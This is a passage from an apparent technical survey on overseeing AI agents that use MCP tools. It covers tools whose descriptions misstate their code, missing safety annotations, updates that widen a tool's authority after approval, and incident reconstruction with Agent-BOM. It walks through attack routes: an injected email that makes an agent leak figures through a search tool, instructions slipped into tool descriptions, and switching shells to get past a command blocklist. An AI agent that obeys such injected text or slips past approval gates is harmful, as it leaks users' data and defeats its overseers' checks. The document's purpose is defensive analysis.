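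Many of the 54 may have gone unused during the recording. At least one mismatch was a real fault. A misconfigured monitoring dashboard did not display data as the code specified, and the application's developers accepted the team's fix. The six connections or components missing from the diagrams are more worrying for an overseer, who could not have found them from the diagrams. In one case, users were contacting the service registry directly. Cao and colleagues list an endpoint that developers exposed by accident as one possible cause of such traffic.

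### Agents that draft and people who review

Someone still has to write down what code rarely records, such as which alternatives the designers rejected. In the industrial organisation that Klatt and colleagues studied, where architects routinely put off updating documents, the researchers gave the first draft to an AI agent. Their Agentic Software Architecture Workflow (A-SAW) has five steps:

1. An architect puts the requirements and other background for a feature in a folder, then starts the agent.
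2. The agent reads the folder, the organisation's system diagrams, a document template and a catalogue that gives every system and database a fixed identifier.
3. It drafts the document and its diagrams, using the catalogue's identifiers and marking gaps as "TODO" instead of guessing.
4. An automated check looks for unknown identifiers and unfilled sections.
5. The architect reviews and signs the document, followed by the chief architect or the system's owner.

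The agent relies on a catalogue and diagrams that people maintain, and source code is not among its standard inputs. The agent runs only when someone starts it.

To evaluate the drafts, Klatt and colleagues deleted 13 existing documents and had the agent regenerate them from their original background material. They scored all documents for completeness, consistency, traceability and whether a reader could understand them without other sources. The 13 drafts averaged 89%, compared with 58% for 19 documents that people had written before the project. In a fairer comparison, between each draft and the document it replaced, the median rose from 67% to 89%. Eleven drafts scored higher, one scored the same and one scored four points lower. The drafts' scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points compared with 19.2 for the manual documents.

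The size of the improvement is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every document once, and Claude models had also produced most of the drafts. Models can favour text from their own family, and the scorer could see from a label which documents came from the agent. The agent also had better templates and richer background material than the original authors, so the researchers treat the 31-point gap as an upper limit on the agent's contribution.

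None of the scores measured whether the drafts matched the running system. The 93% score for consistency meant that the drafts were internally consistent and matched the shared system diagrams. If the office assistant gained a new tool and nobody updated the catalogue or the folder, the agent could produce a complete, consistent and well-formatted document that left the tool out. Some drafts did not even match the catalogue. Four contained identifiers missing from it, and four showed internal systems as external, which could mislead an overseer trying to find out where data leaves the company.

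Human review caught some of the mistakes. Thirteen architects and engineers each generated and reviewed a draft in about half an hour, and nine found or suspected at least one error. One draft described the wrong component. The four who found nothing lacked both knowledge of the feature and time for a proper review. Eleven of the 13 said they would not accept a document that no person had reviewed, but one warned that people sometimes skip the review because the output looks professional.

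The workflow cut drafting time from days or weeks to minutes, but one participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft would take at least a day. People still have to notice that the system has changed. A recovery tool could alert an architect, who could then ask the agent for a new draft, but Klatt and colleagues did not test this combination.

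## MCP tool descriptions that do not match their code

Unlike an out-of-date design document, an inaccurate tool description misleads the agent as well as the people who read it. The office assistant's model picks a tool and fills in the arguments using only the tool's name, input schema and description, without seeing the code that will run. An overseer who works out the assistant's authority from the same tool list doesn't see the code either, and can be misled in the same way.

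MCP does not check whether a tool's description is true. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often descriptions do not match the code across 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers written in Python.

### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues count the name and input schema as part of the description, since the model sees all three. Let *F* be the functions that the description claims and *F′* the functions that the code performs. Let *E* be the effects on the outside world that the description discloses and *E′* the effects that running the code has. A tool is inconsistent if

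*F* ≠ *F′* or *E′* ⊈ *E*.

A tool's description does not match its code if the tool does a different job from the one described or has an effect that the description omits. The second condition covers only omitted effects, so a description that lists an effect the tool never has still passes that part of the test.

The paper's opening example is a tool described as looking up the weather in a city. It does so, but it also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. The developer may have added these steps for harmless reasons, such as improving recommendations. Still, an overseer who read only the description would class the tool as read-only and would not know that it records the places a user asks about.

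The paper divides mismatches into seven subtypes, four for functions and three for effects, and illustrates them with variants of a file-search tool:

| Subtype | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
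| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | First gives every user of the machine full access to the folder |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

In the terms of the reflexion model, an undeclared function is a divergence and an overclaimed one is an absence.

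### How the detector works

The team's detector, DCIChecker, combines static analysis with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It handles each tool in four steps:

1. **Gathering the code.** DCIChecker finds the function behind the tool and follows its calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of stored secrets, with their arguments where it can work them out.
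2. **A direct question.** The model receives the description, the code and the seven subtypes, and judges whether the description and code are consistent.
3. **A reverse question.** The model receives the same material again, but this time its task is to look for an inconsistency.
4. **Arbitration.** If both answers give the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. If they conflict, even if only about the subtype, the model gets a third prompt with both sets of reasons and makes the final decision.

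For the weather tool, the first step would collect the function that fetches the forecast, the helper that saves the city, and the network request to the analytics service. The model could then detect that the description mentions the forecast but not the saved city or the analytics request.

The method uses two opposite questions because a language model's answer depends on how a question is framed. On 400 real tools that two of the authors had labelled by hand, the direct question alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The reverse question found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The two answers conflicted for 153 of the tools, and arbitration decided those cases.

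With all the steps in place, DCIChecker had a precision of 96.00% and a recall of 97.46% on a sample of 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Of the flagged tools, 192 had a real mismatch, as did five of those it had passed. The recall figure is too optimistic for the full set of tools, because DCIChecker passed about eight times as many of them as it flagged. If 2.5% of all the passed tools had mismatches, it missed about 380, and its recall was nearer 83%. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, and anything from about 68% to 94% is plausible.

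DCIChecker did far better than existing scanners on the same 400 tools. Snyk's Agent Scan, a security scanner for agents, flagged 50 of the 197 real mismatches, and the general code scanner Semgrep flagged five. Their low scores are expected because these scanners look for other problems. The comparison also favours DCIChecker because it found 192 of the 197 mismatches in the first place, so the set contains few that only another tool would catch. A second test avoids this problem by using 280 artificial mismatches. DCIChecker found 263 of them. Most of the ones it missed were vague descriptions, and it caught 26 of the 40 in that category.

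### How common mismatches are

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.93%) for descriptions that didn't match their code. That is 11.2% of the tools that had descriptions. Another 2,170 tools (11.3% of the total) had no description. About one tool in five had a mismatched description or none.

Some developers may not realise they are leaving descriptions out. MCP's Python SDK can take a tool's description from the docstring, a comment at the top of the function. If the developer doesn't write a docstring, the description is left blank.

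At least one inconsistent tool turned up on 775 servers, or 35%. This rate is higher than the rate for tools because a server offers several tools, 8.7 on average, and needs only one bad description to count. If mismatches occurred independently, about 60% of servers of that size would have at least one. The real share is lower partly because servers vary in size, and partly because the mismatches cluster. The paper's totals imply this distribution:

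| Inconsistent tools found on a server | Servers | Inconsistent tools in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,439 | 0 |
| One | 427 | 427 |
| Two | 165 | 330 |
| Three or more | 183 | 1,150 |

8% of the servers had 60% of the mismatches. On servers with more than one mismatch, two thirds were of that server's most common subtype, probably because the same developers wrote the tools in the same way. An overseer who finds one false description should check every other tool on that server before moving to another server.

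The rate per server matters more for an agent's users, because an agent usually connects to whole servers. If the office assistant's mail server and file server were picked at random from this set, the chance that at least one had an inconsistent tool would be 58%. This figure is a rough guide at best, because a company would presumably choose more carefully and the study covers only Python servers.

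*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449, almost a third, gave wrong meanings for parameters. It attributes the general state of descriptions to a habit of writing them last, after the code.

### Overclaims, vagueness and hidden actions

Many of the mismatches behind the one-in-ten rate don't conceal anything from someone who relies on descriptions to work out what an agent can do. The largest group, 35.4%, were overclaims. If `search_files` is described as searching cloud storage but can't, the employee gets a worse answer and the overseer overestimates the assistant's authority. Vague descriptions are also less dangerous than they might seem, since an overseer who reads "Process some data" can see that it doesn't explain what the tool does and ask for the code. The tool with that description only inserted two values into a fixed sentence.

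Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools, which is one in 40 of those examined. That rate is probably the best starting point for estimating how often a description hides something relevant to permissions. It is likely too low because it excludes undeclared functions, such as an unexpected search of cloud storage, and misclaimed ones, such as a search tool that deletes files.

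The figure also misses some of the worst cases because the count gives each tool only one main subtype. Shi and colleagues found a tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange whose description says the user must explicitly approve each order, but the code submits orders immediately. The paper lists this as both an overclaim and a state mutation. Another tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploads the file to an outside company, which the paper lists as both an overclaim and a data leak. When a description overclaims a safeguard, the overseer underestimates the tool's authority, just as when a design document lists an approval gate that doesn't exist.

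It therefore makes sense to sort mismatches by what they would change in the graph. An overclaimed safeguard, an undisclosed destination for data or an undisclosed change to files should be fixed before anyone uses the tool, while an overclaimed feature can be fixed later. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,907 cases would fall into each group.

It also doesn't estimate how many of the mismatches are deliberate. One tool is described as only echoing a message, but it also returns a secret key from the server's settings. This could be leftover debugging code or an attack, and the effect on the user would be the same. But DCIChecker is better suited to finding mistakes than deliberate concealment, because it doesn't follow calls into outside libraries, where an attacker could hide the behaviour.

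### Missing safety annotations

Free text is hard for a program to check, so MCP also has four optional safety annotations. Two are the read-only and destructive labels, and the other two indicate whether a call is safe to repeat and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. When a server leaves them out, Model Context Protocol has applications assume that the tool may make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world.

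In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) measured how often servers leave them out. The official registry listed 24,135 servers in August. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 worked, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and two were no longer available.

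The working servers offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no safety annotations. In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, of which 16 worked, the figure was 41.5%. The best-known servers therefore give too favourable an impression of MCP.

Every server in the random sample annotated either all of its tools or none. This makes the 58.8% less precise than would be expected from a sample of 2,766 tools, because a single server offered 300 of them. Without that server, the figure would be either 54% or 66%, depending on whether it annotated its tools. Counting servers instead of tools gives a more stable figure. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 122 (63%) had no annotations.

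All 2,766 tools had a valid input schema, and all but seven had a description. In the Python study, 11.3% lacked one. The difference may be because the two samples use different programming languages and Afsar could count only servers that worked. Neither a valid schema nor the presence of a description shows that the description is true, since a tool that secretly uploads files can have both.

Other counts of missing annotations vary widely. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected 98,291 tools from servers that run on their operators' own machines. Only 26.0% had no annotations, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four annotations on each, mostly to the same values. Without that publisher, the share with none rises to 47.2%. Its tools also show that an annotation may come from a template rather than from someone's judgement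 about the particular tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found no annotations on 82% of 1,856 tools.

At present, a missing annotation makes little difference to users, since most applications ignore the annotations. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and agent frameworks. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Most of the 39 never asked for approval, and some asked regardless of the annotation.

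Applications could follow the standard's cautious assumption and ask for approval unless a tool is marked as safe. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect by pairing a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications they studied. By default, 60.7% of these pairs had no enforced approval. The cautious rule would cut this share to 5.4%, and all the remaining pairs would involve destructive tools that their servers had marked as safe. False annotations would become the main gap, since a server could avoid the approval step by mislabelling a tool.

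The cautious rule would also produce many unnecessary prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs in which the user must approve the call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users who see so many prompts may start approving them without reading. Accurate annotations would reduce the number of prompts, so servers that omit them make the rule harder for users to tolerate.

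### What this means for permission analysis

Suppose an overseer builds the office assistant's graph from its tool list. The description of `search_files` mentions only a search of the project folder, so the graph has one way out of the company, through `send_message` and its approval gate. But the code also uploads each search term to an analytics service, as in the data-leakage example above. An outsider could then send an email telling the agent to read the budget and search for a phrase containing its figures. The figures would leave the company in the search term without anyone's approval. The reachability computation would miss this path because the graph has no edge from `search_files` to the analytics service.

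A gateway policy that allowed ordinary searches wouldn't close the path either, because the gateway can't monitor what the server does with a search term.

Even an accurate description may not tell an overseer which files a tool can reach. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) studied servers that run on the user's own machine, where approving a call usually lets the server's code use all of the user's file permissions. One example is Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to a folder of code. The server's `git_add` tool marks a file for inclusion in the next saved version, and a second tool displays the marked changes. The paper found that `git_add` would accept a file from outside the folder, such as one containing passwords, and that the second tool would then show the file's contents to the agent. Both tools matched their descriptions, but neither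 description stated a limit on which files the tool could reach.

An overseer can therefore use the description to learn what a tool is for, but should rely on the limits the system enforces to determine what it can do. For `search_files`, these would be the credential's access to the shared drive, a sandbox that hides the rest of the machine and a network rule that blocks every destination except the drive. The network rule would block the upload to the analytics service regardless of what the code or description contained. If nobody can establish such limits, it is safest to assume that the tool can do anything its server's permissions allow. This will overstate the authority of many harmless tools, but the overseer won't miss a path because of a badly written description.

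The tool list can also depend on who requests it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's credential permits. An auditor who connects with a restricted test account might see two tools when the agent sees ten, so the auditor should use the agent's level of access.

Descriptions are more reliable for statistics about many tools than for analysis of a single agent, which one wrong description can invalidate. A tool that hides its side effects could be misclassified in Stein's data, but if only a few per cent of tools do so, this could not explain why action tools' share of usage more than doubled.

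Checking descriptions against code, as DCIChecker does, is worthwhile when the code is available. Shi and colleagues want registries to require evidence of this check before publishing a server, especially for tools that can do serious damage. Customers often can't run the check themselves. By Afsar's count, half of the servers in the registry were available only as remote services. The operators of these services don't have to show anyone the code, and they can change it after a check.

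## MCP tools that change after approval

A company's approval of a tool often still applies after the server's operator rewrites the tool's description, adds arguments or replaces the code. How soon an overseer needs to review the tool again depends on how quickly servers change and which parts change.

### How fast registry entries change

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue where developers list their servers. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 copies of it, dated from 30 April to 28 July 2026. In those 89 days the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966, and 19,099 different servers appeared in at least one copy. For each server, Bharti computed one hash of the full registry record and another of the description alone.

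Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records and 3.3% of the descriptions had changed. Three quarters of the servers kept the same record throughout, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

This unevenness spoils an obvious calculation. On the median day, 1.465% of servers changed their records. An overseer might assume that the same share of the remaining servers changes each day, so that the share changed after 30 days is

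1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%.

That is three times the measured figure. After 89 days the formula gives 73%, but the measured figure is 19%. The formula would be right if each day's changes fell on a new random selection of servers, but most fell on servers that had changed before. Of the 18,748 servers with enough observations, 4,652 accounted for all 15,805 changes, an average of 3.4 each. An overseer who trusted the formula would expect half of an audit's records to be out of date after about 47 days, and would schedule far more full audits than necessary.

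The averages are a poor guide to any one server because new servers change much more often than old ones. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A company that adopts a newly listed server should therefore check it more often at first.

### Why re-checking the busiest servers misses most changes

Bharti tested whether an auditor with limited time could re-check only the few servers that make most of the changes. The top 5% of servers, ranked by past description changes, included only 19–22% of the listed servers whose descriptions later changed.

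Past changes do predict future ones. Of the servers whose descriptions changed in the first half of the study, 13.8% changed again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. The trouble is that only about 5% of servers had any past description change to go on. Applied to 1,000 servers, these rates give the following:

- 50 servers have changed before, and about 7 of them change again.
- 950 servers have not, and about 27 of them change for the first time.

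Re-checking all 50 would catch 7 of the 34 changes, or about a fifth. Any further checks would have to be on servers with no history, and the ranking gives no basis for choosing among them. The ranking also omits servers that join the registry later, which make up about half of all servers whose descriptions change.

Bharti instead recommends storing a hash of the exact text with every audit finding and repeating the audit when the current text no longer matches. For the whole registry, this would require about 39 new checks a day. A weekly sweep of every server would cover new arrivals but require about 2,700 checks a day.

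The author runs a commercial scanner, but the recommendation rests on data that anyone can download. The scanner also needed the recommended fix, since 747 (4%) of its 18,543 live verdicts were about text that the registry no longer published. In about half of those cases, the text was already out of date when it was scanned, because the scanner was using an old copy of the registry. Hashing would not have prevented these errors, so an auditor also needs to check that the scanner's copy is current.

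### What the registry leaves out

The descriptions in this study are registry blurbs of at most 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that an agent reads, which the registry does not store. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August and found no tool definitions in any of them, because the format has no place for them. A server can therefore add a tool without changing its registry entry.

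Kraishan then looked at the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version and compared their successive versions. For 40.6% of these servers, the meaning or destination of an entry changed at least once while its identifiers stayed the same. The most serious cases were the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their remote service to a different host. If the office assistant's mail server did this, an employee's mail could start passing through another company's machine, and the protocol would not notify the application. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

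The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. It counts any rewritten blurb as a change of meaning, however small the edit, and 36.4% of the servers had one. It also excludes servers with only one version. The roughly 3,600 affected servers are 17% of the registry, and their changes accumulated over up to eleven months, so the result is consistent with three quarters of servers staying the same for three months.

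Measuring how often the tools themselves change requires installing old releases and requesting their tool lists. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, 32.5% of the servers' original tools had changed and another 22.1% had disappeared. These figures cover each server's whole published history, so they are not a monthly rate, and many of the changes only reworded a description. An overseer who watched only the registry would still miss most of this activity.

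An MCP server can notify an application when its tool list changes. Since the July revision, the protocol also has servers state how long an application may treat the list as fresh. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind that feature, calls this time an estimate and allows a server to change its tools before it runs out. Both mechanisms help an application get the latest list, but neither requires it to ask whether the user still approves of the tools on the list. The only effect of following them perfectly may be that the application starts using an expanded tool sooner.

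### A compatible update that adds authority

Asking users to approve every change would be safe but tiresome, and many changes are harmless. Programmers usually sort updates by whether they are backward compatible, meaning every call that worked before still works. But a compatible update can give an agent more authority.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), a paper accepted for a conference next February, gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server whose `execute_command` tool runs commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command.

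The update is compatible because every old call still works, but it also lets the agent choose the shell. Suppose a company blocks dangerous commands with a rule written for one shell. Another shell may have a different command for deleting files, which the rule doesn't recognise, so the agent could get past the rule by switching shells.

### The non-amplification rule

SchemaCaps is a program that sits between the agent and its servers and decides whether an approval should survive an update. Let [*S*] be the set of calls that the approved input schema accepts, and [*S′*] the set that the new one accepts. The update is backward compatible if

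[*S*] ⊆ [*S′*].

Now let *K* be the arguments that carry authority, and π*ₖ*[*S*] the combinations of values they can take in accepted calls. The update is non-amplifying if

π*ₖ*[*S′*] ⊆ π*ₖ*[*S*].

Compatibility requires the new schema to accept everything the old one did, while non-amplification requires it to accept no new values for arguments that carry authority. In Desktop Commander, `shell` could only be absent before the change, but afterwards it could be absent or contain any text. Because the new schema allows values the old one didn't, the user has to approve the tool again.

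The rule compares combinations of arguments because checking each argument separately can miss a change. Suppose a tool requires either a file's ID or its path, and an update makes both optional. Before the update, a call could omit either argument but not both. Now it can omit both, which leaves the server to choose the file.

An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. By default, SchemaCaps treats every argument as carrying authority, though a company can list the ones it considers harmless. SchemaCaps doesn't infer authority from an argument's name, since a server could pick a harmless-sounding one. It also requires approval whenever it can't establish that an update is safe.

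Applied to the office assistant, the default rule would work as follows, assuming that the old schemas reject undeclared arguments:

| Update | Do old calls still work? | Does the agent gain authority? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_message` gains an optional blind-copy field | Yes | Yes | New approval |
| `send_message` accepts only company addresses | Some don't | No | Approval stays |
| `search_files` gains a limit on the number of results | Yes | No | New approval, unless the company has listed the argument as harmless |
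| `search_files` starts uploading search terms, with the same schema | Yes | The schema can't show | Approval stays |

Ameur and colleagues also proved that a chain of non-amplifying updates can't add authority that is visible in the schema. A server therefore can't get past the rule by expanding a tool in small steps. The proof assumes that the program judges each step correctly, which the researchers tested but did not prove. Testing showed that an earlier version of the program silently accepted 27 updates that added authority in an artificial benchmark. After a fix, the program accepted none in that benchmark or in a second one.

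### How many approvals each rule requires

The researchers ran 604 releases of 39 public servers, dating from January 2025 to September 2026. Between successive releases they found 1,197 changes to a tool's input schema, of which 580 were compatible. Among the compatible changes, 412 (71%) widened something. An application that checked only for compatibility would have accepted all 412.

Most of the 412 were probably not dangerous, because the default rule counts even a new limit on search results. A simple program that looked for suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the compatible changes. When the researchers judged the arguments themselves, they confirmed 66 of these and found 10 more the program had missed. So at least 76 of the compatible updates added or widened an argument that carries authority. One server, Firecrawl, gained a `webhookUrl` argument. A webhook is an address to which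 a service automatically sends data, so the argument can give an agent a new way to send data outside.

These 76 cases show that the problem is real, but they don't measure how common it is. The sample consisted of official reference servers and popular packages, and all 84 flagged changes came from six servers. Two of the six accounted for 62 of the changes, one by adding two file-path arguments to each of 37 tools. The official reference servers had no flagged changes.

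How often users would have to approve an existing tool again depends on the rule:

| Rule | When the user must approve again | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Any change, including to the description | 2,004 |
| Pin the input schema | Any change to the schema | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps, default setting | The change may add authority | 645 |
| Compatibility | Some old calls no longer work | 617 |

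Pinning means storing the approved version, or a hash of it, and treating any difference as a new tool. SchemaCaps requires about half as many approvals as pinning the schema and only slightly more than the compatibility rule, but SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule mostly stop different updates. The compatibility rule stops 617 changes that break old calls and none of the 412 that widened something. SchemaCaps stops all 412, plus 233 others.

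The reduction in approval requests is smaller in practice than in the table, because every rule also requires approval for new tools, and the servers added 907 of them. Including those, the total is 1,552 requests for SchemaCaps and 2,104 for pinning the schema, a reduction of about a quarter. Ameur and colleagues worry that even 645 requests would lead people to approve without reading, but they did not test the rule on users.

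SchemaCaps also doesn't check descriptions, a significant weakness because the agent reads them. A server could leave the schema alone and add an instruction to the description, such as one to copy every message to an outside address. Pinning the whole definition would catch this. A company could apply SchemaCaps to the schema and pin the description, but 807 of the 2,004 approvals under full pinning were for changes to a description or title alone, so this would bring back many of the approvals that SchemaCaps avoids.

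### What current applications do

In September, the same researchers examined how eight products respond when an approved tool's schema widens. They found none that asks for a new approval, although they could not determine how two of them, Claude Desktop and Cursor, behave. VS Code, a code editor, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval survives the change. Claude Code's documentation likewise describes permission rules that match tool names. The security scanner mcp-scan stored a hash of only the tool's description, so it missed changes to the schema.

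The evidence varies in strength because the researchers ran four of the products, read the source code of VS Code and relied on documentation for the other three. Three of the eight are also kits for developers, who could add their own approval step. One of these, Vercel's AI SDK, has an optional check for changed tools. According to source code comments reproduced by Socket, the check hashes each tool's description, input schema and title, and the application must store the approved hashes and respond to a change. The comments don't list safety annotations among the hashed fields, so a tool that lost its read-only label would keep the same hash. FastMCP, another kit, offers no standard hash because the fields that matter differ between applications, according to its *tool fingerprinting* guide.

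ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, is stricter for business customers. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a workspace keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. When the administrator refreshes the list, new tools are off by default and changes to existing ones appear as a comparison with the old version. The main gap is that ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a server changes, so they have to remember to check.

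The snapshot also fixes only what the agent sees. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a forum thread about public ChatGPT apps, explains that the tool list is locked when a developer submits an app, but calls still go to the developer's live server. The developer can therefore change what an approved tool does without changing the snapshot.

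### The same call with a different effect

An MCP tool can even change after a person approves a call but before the call runs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) demonstrates this with GitHub's MCP server, which has a tool for creating code repositories. If a call contains only the repository's name, version 1.4 creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one.

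Suppose an agent reads version 1.4's tool list, leaves the privacy setting out of its call and waits for a person's approval. Meanwhile, the operator has a problem with 1.4 and goes back to 1.3. The person then approves the unchanged call, which runs on version 1.3 and makes the company's code public.

An application could have detected this change by requesting the tool list again before sending the call, because the two versions' lists differ. That check would miss some other changes. Two versions of an MCP server for Git present the same tool in the same way, but the newer one rejects a dangerous argument that the older one lets create a file. In read-only mode, the newer of two versions of DBHub, a database server, refuses a call that the older one carries out, changing the database. Both newer versions had closed a security hole, so an operator who returns to an old version, or updates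 some machines before others, can reopen the hole without any visible change to the tool.

Kim and Kang also tested the delay with a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an artificial tool that had a default recipient. They changed the default while calls were waiting for permission, and all 12 calls went to the new recipient. The approval gate on the office assistant's `send_message` would have the same weakness if the employee approved a message that relied on a default.

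The proposed remedy is to record which version of the server the agent was using when it wrote the call, and to let another version run the call only if the effect would stay within what the person approved. In one test, six approved calls were waiting when version 1.4 of the GitHub server shut down. Three specified a private repository, and three left the setting out. Requiring version 1.4 blocked all six. Letting version 1.3 run them completed all six but made three repositories public. The new method completed the three calls that specified a private repository and blocked the other three, which were unsafe to run.

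The method requires an expert to write a profile of how each tool's code handles its arguments. With four such profiles, it handled 29 of 32 releases automatically and referred the other three to a person. It also requires the source code and control over which version runs, so customers who use someone else's remote server usually can't apply it. But they can have agents state important settings explicitly. In the GitHub case, both versions created a private repository when the call specified one. This won't always work, since an older version of an Azure server in the same study had no working setting to turn off public network access.

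Hashing doesn't solve the problem either. *ToolContractGate* (2026) presents a program that checks each call against a stored, trusted description of the tool. It acknowledges that the program would allow calls to a tool that kept its name, schema and read-only label even if the system behind the tool started writing records. The program also hashes its files only when it starts, so later edits go unchecked until the next restart.

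### Testing behaviour with ProbeID

If a change doesn't alter the tool's description, an overseer can look for it by calling the tool and examining the responses. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. When a company first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 valid test calls (probes) and stores the responses. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID repeats some or all of the probes and measures how much the new responses differ from the old ones, ignoring details expected to vary, such as timestamps. If the difference is too large, ProbeID blocks the agent from using the tool.

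The researchers tried this on an agent doing 16 tasks with four servers. They replaced some of the tools with versions that had the same descriptions but returned altered results, then compared each response with what the original tool returned for the same call.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received a false value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a false value | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) |
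| Calls refused | None | 102 |

ProbeID removed most of the false values, but more than half of the tasks still received at least one. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour, and sending more of the same probes would not have helped. One of these tools works on data the agent created earlier, but the probes referred to data that didn't exist.

The agent had a perfect task success score in every condition, including the one in which 15 tasks received false values. A company that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the replacements.

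In this test, ProbeID sent each tool's entire set of probes for every check, up to 512 calls, which can take minutes with a slow remote tool. Requiring responses to match exactly needed only 64 calls to catch every replacement that the probes could reveal, or 32 under a sharper statistical test devised afterwards. But exact matching works less well for tools whose answers vary naturally, as they did for 16 of the 59 real tools the researchers examined.

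Small changes are harder to catch. If an altered tool misbehaves on one input in 20, 64 random probes have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, chance of triggering the misbehavior at least once. But ProbeID's standard threshold allows some difference, so it can still miss the change. In a separate test, ProbeID missed changes affecting one input in 20 on 14 of 22 tools, even with all the probes.

Chen and colleagues also repeated their probes on those 59 real tools eleven times over eleven weeks, with the server versions pinned. Seven tools still changed their responses. Three were weather tools whose data had been updated. Another three returned differently worded errors after a reinstallation, because the pinned server relied on an unpinned library. The seventh tool recommends pages from Amazon's documentation, and by day 55 its answers were completely different although the recorded version was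 the same. None of these changes looked malicious, but they show that a version number in a bill of materials doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. An overseer using ProbeID would also have to investigate harmless changes and record new reference responses.

The method can't detect a side effect that leaves the response unchanged. A `search_files` that secretly uploaded search terms would still return the right files and pass every probe. Probing also requires running the tool, so Chen and colleagues restrict it to read-only tools and sandboxes. This rules out live testing of `send_message`, the tool that matters most in the office assistant, because probing it could send 512 real messages in the employee's name.

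## Agent-BOM: reconstructing an incident from a graph

When a harmful action gets past every check on a tool, overseers have to work backwards from the damage. They usually begin with a log, which lists events in order. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, points out that, unlike a log, a graph of the run can show which events depended on which others.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph of this sort, called Agent-BOM. Unlike a bill of materials such as AgentRiskBOM, it records what an agent did during a run as well as what the agent is made of.

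### One log entry, three explanations

Suppose the office assistant now has a `delete_folder` tool and a long-term memory, in which it saves notes for later sessions. A folder called Drafts disappears from the shared drive, and the log contains this line:

```
2026-06-08 10:14:07  delete_folder  path=/Shared/Drafts  status=success
```

At least three different histories would produce it:

- The employee asked the assistant to delete the folder.
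- The employee asked for something vaguer, such as freeing up space, and the assistant picked the folder.
- The assistant read a document that contained an instruction to delete the folder, and followed it.

The employee authorised the deletion in the first case but not in the last, and the middle case is debatable. The log shows only that the assistant's credential allowed the deletion, not whether the employee authorised it. Li and colleagues also use a deleted file as their example, and add that the cause could be something left in the agent's memory or a deceptive message from another agent.

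### Six questions for an investigator

Li and colleagues break an investigation into six questions:

1. **Entry:** Where did the risk enter the system?
2. **Evolution:** How did it change while the agent worked?
3. **Persistence:** Did it outlast the task, for example in memory?
4. **Spread:** Did it reach other agents?
5. **Trigger:** Why did the agent take the dangerous action?
6. **Impact:** What harm did the action do?

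The log line contains only part of the answer to the last question. Reading the agent's code won't reveal the trigger either, because the agent deletes a folder in response to text its model has already received, which may come from several sources and from sessions weeks apart.

### The two layers of the graph

Agent-BOM has a static layer and a runtime layer. The static layer contains the agent's lasting parts: its code, model, prompts, tools, skills (packaged add-ons) and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains the steps of one run: external inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations of the actions' results.

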